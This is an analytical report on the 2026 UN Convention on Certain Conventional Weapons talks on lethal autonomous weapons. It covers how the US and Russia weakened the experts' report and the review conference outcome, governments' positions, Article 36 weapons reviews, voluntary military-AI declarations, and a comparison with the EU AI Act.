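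American and Russian diplomats then spent nearly 15 hours revising the text on the last day, with the UN's cameras off and observers out of the room. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation, they removed a requirement that the weapons be "predictable" and "reliable", a provision on ethics, and a duty for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The final text also lost its references to explainability and traceability. The duty to review targets matters most here because it was the provision most relevant to how the US military has reportedly used Claude in Iran.

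The group adopted the report by consensus on September 4. It keeps the description of LAWS and the statement that compliance with international law requires human control and judgment. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counts both as positive, but blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the rest of the report.

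### What the main governments want, and why

The United States thinks the law of war already governs these weapons and prefers something closer to guidelines. *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) reported that the US position had hardened over six months and that it had formally lobbied at least six countries. A week later the American delegate called the report a success, but asked for several more years to work out how existing rules apply to lethal autonomous weapons systems and when a modified weapon needs a new review. That request is hard to reconcile with the claim that existing law is enough, because a commander in the field can't reasonably be expected to know what the law requires if experts need years to work it out.

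Russia went further at the same meeting, which is recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Its delegate saw no convincing case for any new restriction, argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control.

China takes a position in between. It supports developing rules within the convention, but only by consensus. In 2022 it proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its definition was so narrow that few armies would want a weapon that met it (the weapon must be impossible to stop once launched, for example), so the ban would barely restrict China.

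India's delegate argued that states "inhabit different security realities", that rules should not stigmatize a technology or slow legitimate research, and that the talks should stay in a forum where the major military powers take part. India prefers more discussion to a negotiation, and could use the time to compare how countries apply the principles they have already agreed on.

In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states seeking a treaty, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. Austria's delegate argued that the technology was spreading too fast for more deliberation and that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way. South Africa thought that going back to discussion after more than a decade would be hard to justify, but it opposed moving the subject to another forum.

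Any treaty on autonomous weapons would be hard to verify. A drone that waits for a soldier's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other. An inspector could count missiles, but could not easily tell which drones a state had set to fire by themselves. This weakness is serious but not decisive, because compliance with the law of war is also hard to verify, and that law still influences how armies train and what they buy.

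### One word at the review conference

The convention's review conference opened on November 16, 2026. Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) had proposed starting treaty negotiations. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) followed the wording hour by hour. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but the Associated Press described the same outcome.

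A clear majority at first backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening the key phrases were in square brackets, which mark disputed text. During Friday night the "protocol" became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements". At about 2 a.m. the proposal on the screen was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly still objected. By 3:30 a.m. "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

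The parties now have until 2028 to elaborate an instrument whose legal status is undecided. Under the 2021 mandate in United Nations (2022), experts were to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". Moving from "possible measures" to "an instrument" took five years and is modest progress. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" but conceded that others might see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations under way by the end of 2026.

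The majority has other options. In September, Panama's delegate pointed to Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol, though adopting the protocol there could again require consensus. Supporters could also negotiate a treaty among themselves outside the convention, as governments did with landmines in 1997.

The landmine treaty offers evidence for both supporters and skeptics of a treaty on autonomous weapons. It made landmines disreputable even among armies that never joined, and most countries gave them up. But the United States, Russia and China stayed out, and after Russia's invasion of Ukraine five European members, including Poland and Finland, announced that they were leaving. An autonomous weapons treaty would probably be harder to keep, because drones that can operate despite jamming are more useful to a modern army than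 mines. It would still be worth having because it would set a public standard for the countries that joined, but it would not bind the armies whose conduct most worries its supporters.

### Article 36 reviews and voluntary declarations

In the meantime, governments rely heavily on Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It requires a state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Russia and China are parties to the protocol, but India and the United States are not.

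A reviewer can assess a rifle by testing a few, but a weapon that picks its own targets is harder to review because its mistakes depend on terrain and weather and can change with a software update. Under the December draft, states were to review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects and attacks targets. France and the United States both listed reviews of modified weapons among the subjects left for later.

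Article 36 doesn't prescribe a review procedure or require an independent reviewer or publication, and few governments are known to run regular reviews. The draft encouraged states to share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) objected to wording that separated the review section from states' "legal obligations", because for many states the review is itself an obligation.

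Countries have also made voluntary commitments on military AI. The United States launched a declaration in 2023 that nearly 60 countries, not including Russia or China, had endorsed by late 2024. It commits them to legal reviews, testing, training and the ability to deactivate a system that does not behave as intended. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. At a February 2026 summit in Spain on military AI, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a set of principles, and the United States and China did not.

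Governments can adopt declarations quickly, and declarations can cover software that only recommends targets, which the Geneva text mostly doesn't. But a government can stop honoring a declaration without telling anyone, and the American refusal in Spain came only three years after Washington launched its own declaration. The General Assembly has also begun separate discussions on military AI in general, with a meeting in Geneva in June.

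### The five questions for the EU and the UN

The elected European Parliament and ministers from national governments wrote the AI Act, while diplomats wrote the Geneva text. Influence in Geneva depended partly on the size of a delegation's staff. The American and Russian delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number in many other delegations.

Under the EU AI Act, police register their high-risk systems in a part of the EU database that is closed to the public. States usually keep their Article 36 weapons reviews secret, so outsiders can rarely find out whether a state did one.

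National authorities enforce the Act. They can fine a company up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover for a banned practice, but each country decides whether its public bodies can be fined. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to these authorities. The Geneva text has no enforcement mechanism, and a civilian wounded by an autonomous weapon could not rely on it in court.

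The EU took about eight months to propose and pass its postponement, which shows that a statute can be loosened fairly fast when governments and industry both want it. In the Geneva talks, a single state can block stronger rules.

The AI Act covers police and companies in 27 countries but not armies or intelligence services. A CCW instrument would cover weapons in armed conflict but not police, border guards or surveillance. Even if both worked as intended, neither would cover an intelligence service's use of AI to analyse its own country's citizens.
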